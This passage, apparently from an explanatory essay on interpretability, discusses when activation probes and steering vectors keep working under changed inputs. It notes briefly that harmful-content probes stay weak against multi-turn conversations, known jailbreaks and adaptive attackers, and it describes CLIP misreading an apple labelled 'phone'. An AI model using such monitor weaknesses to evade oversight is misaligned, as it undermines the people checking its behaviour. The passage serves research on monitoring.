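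The researchers could make that repair because they understood how the probe combined its scores. Nobody had a comparable account of what made the activations look harmful. Other changes were harder to handle. Conversations with several turns and known jailbreaks remained partly unsolved, and the new designs did little against attackers who adapted to them. Passing uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model reduced errors further.

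Probes sometimes keep working when the inputs change. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for detecting when a model mixes up which facts in a prompt belong together outperformed the model's own confidence in all six models tested, even with new vocabulary or new distracting text. Steering, like monitoring, can fail when the inputs change. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a direction learned from one set of examples may not suit new topics or styles, because the activations can be arranged differently. Researchers who don't know what drives a feature have to run tests to learn which changes matter.

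A readable label doesn't show that an explanation is finished. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the Google DeepMind team had expected probes built from sparse autoencoder features to cope better with new kinds of data, because people could interpret the features. That expectation mostly turned out to be false.

Knowing what a feature responds to, and how the model uses it, can help where testing falls short. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies it as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests didn't reveal this. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to predict. Kästner and Crook point out that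 the same weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner, because nobody can test every object and label in advance.
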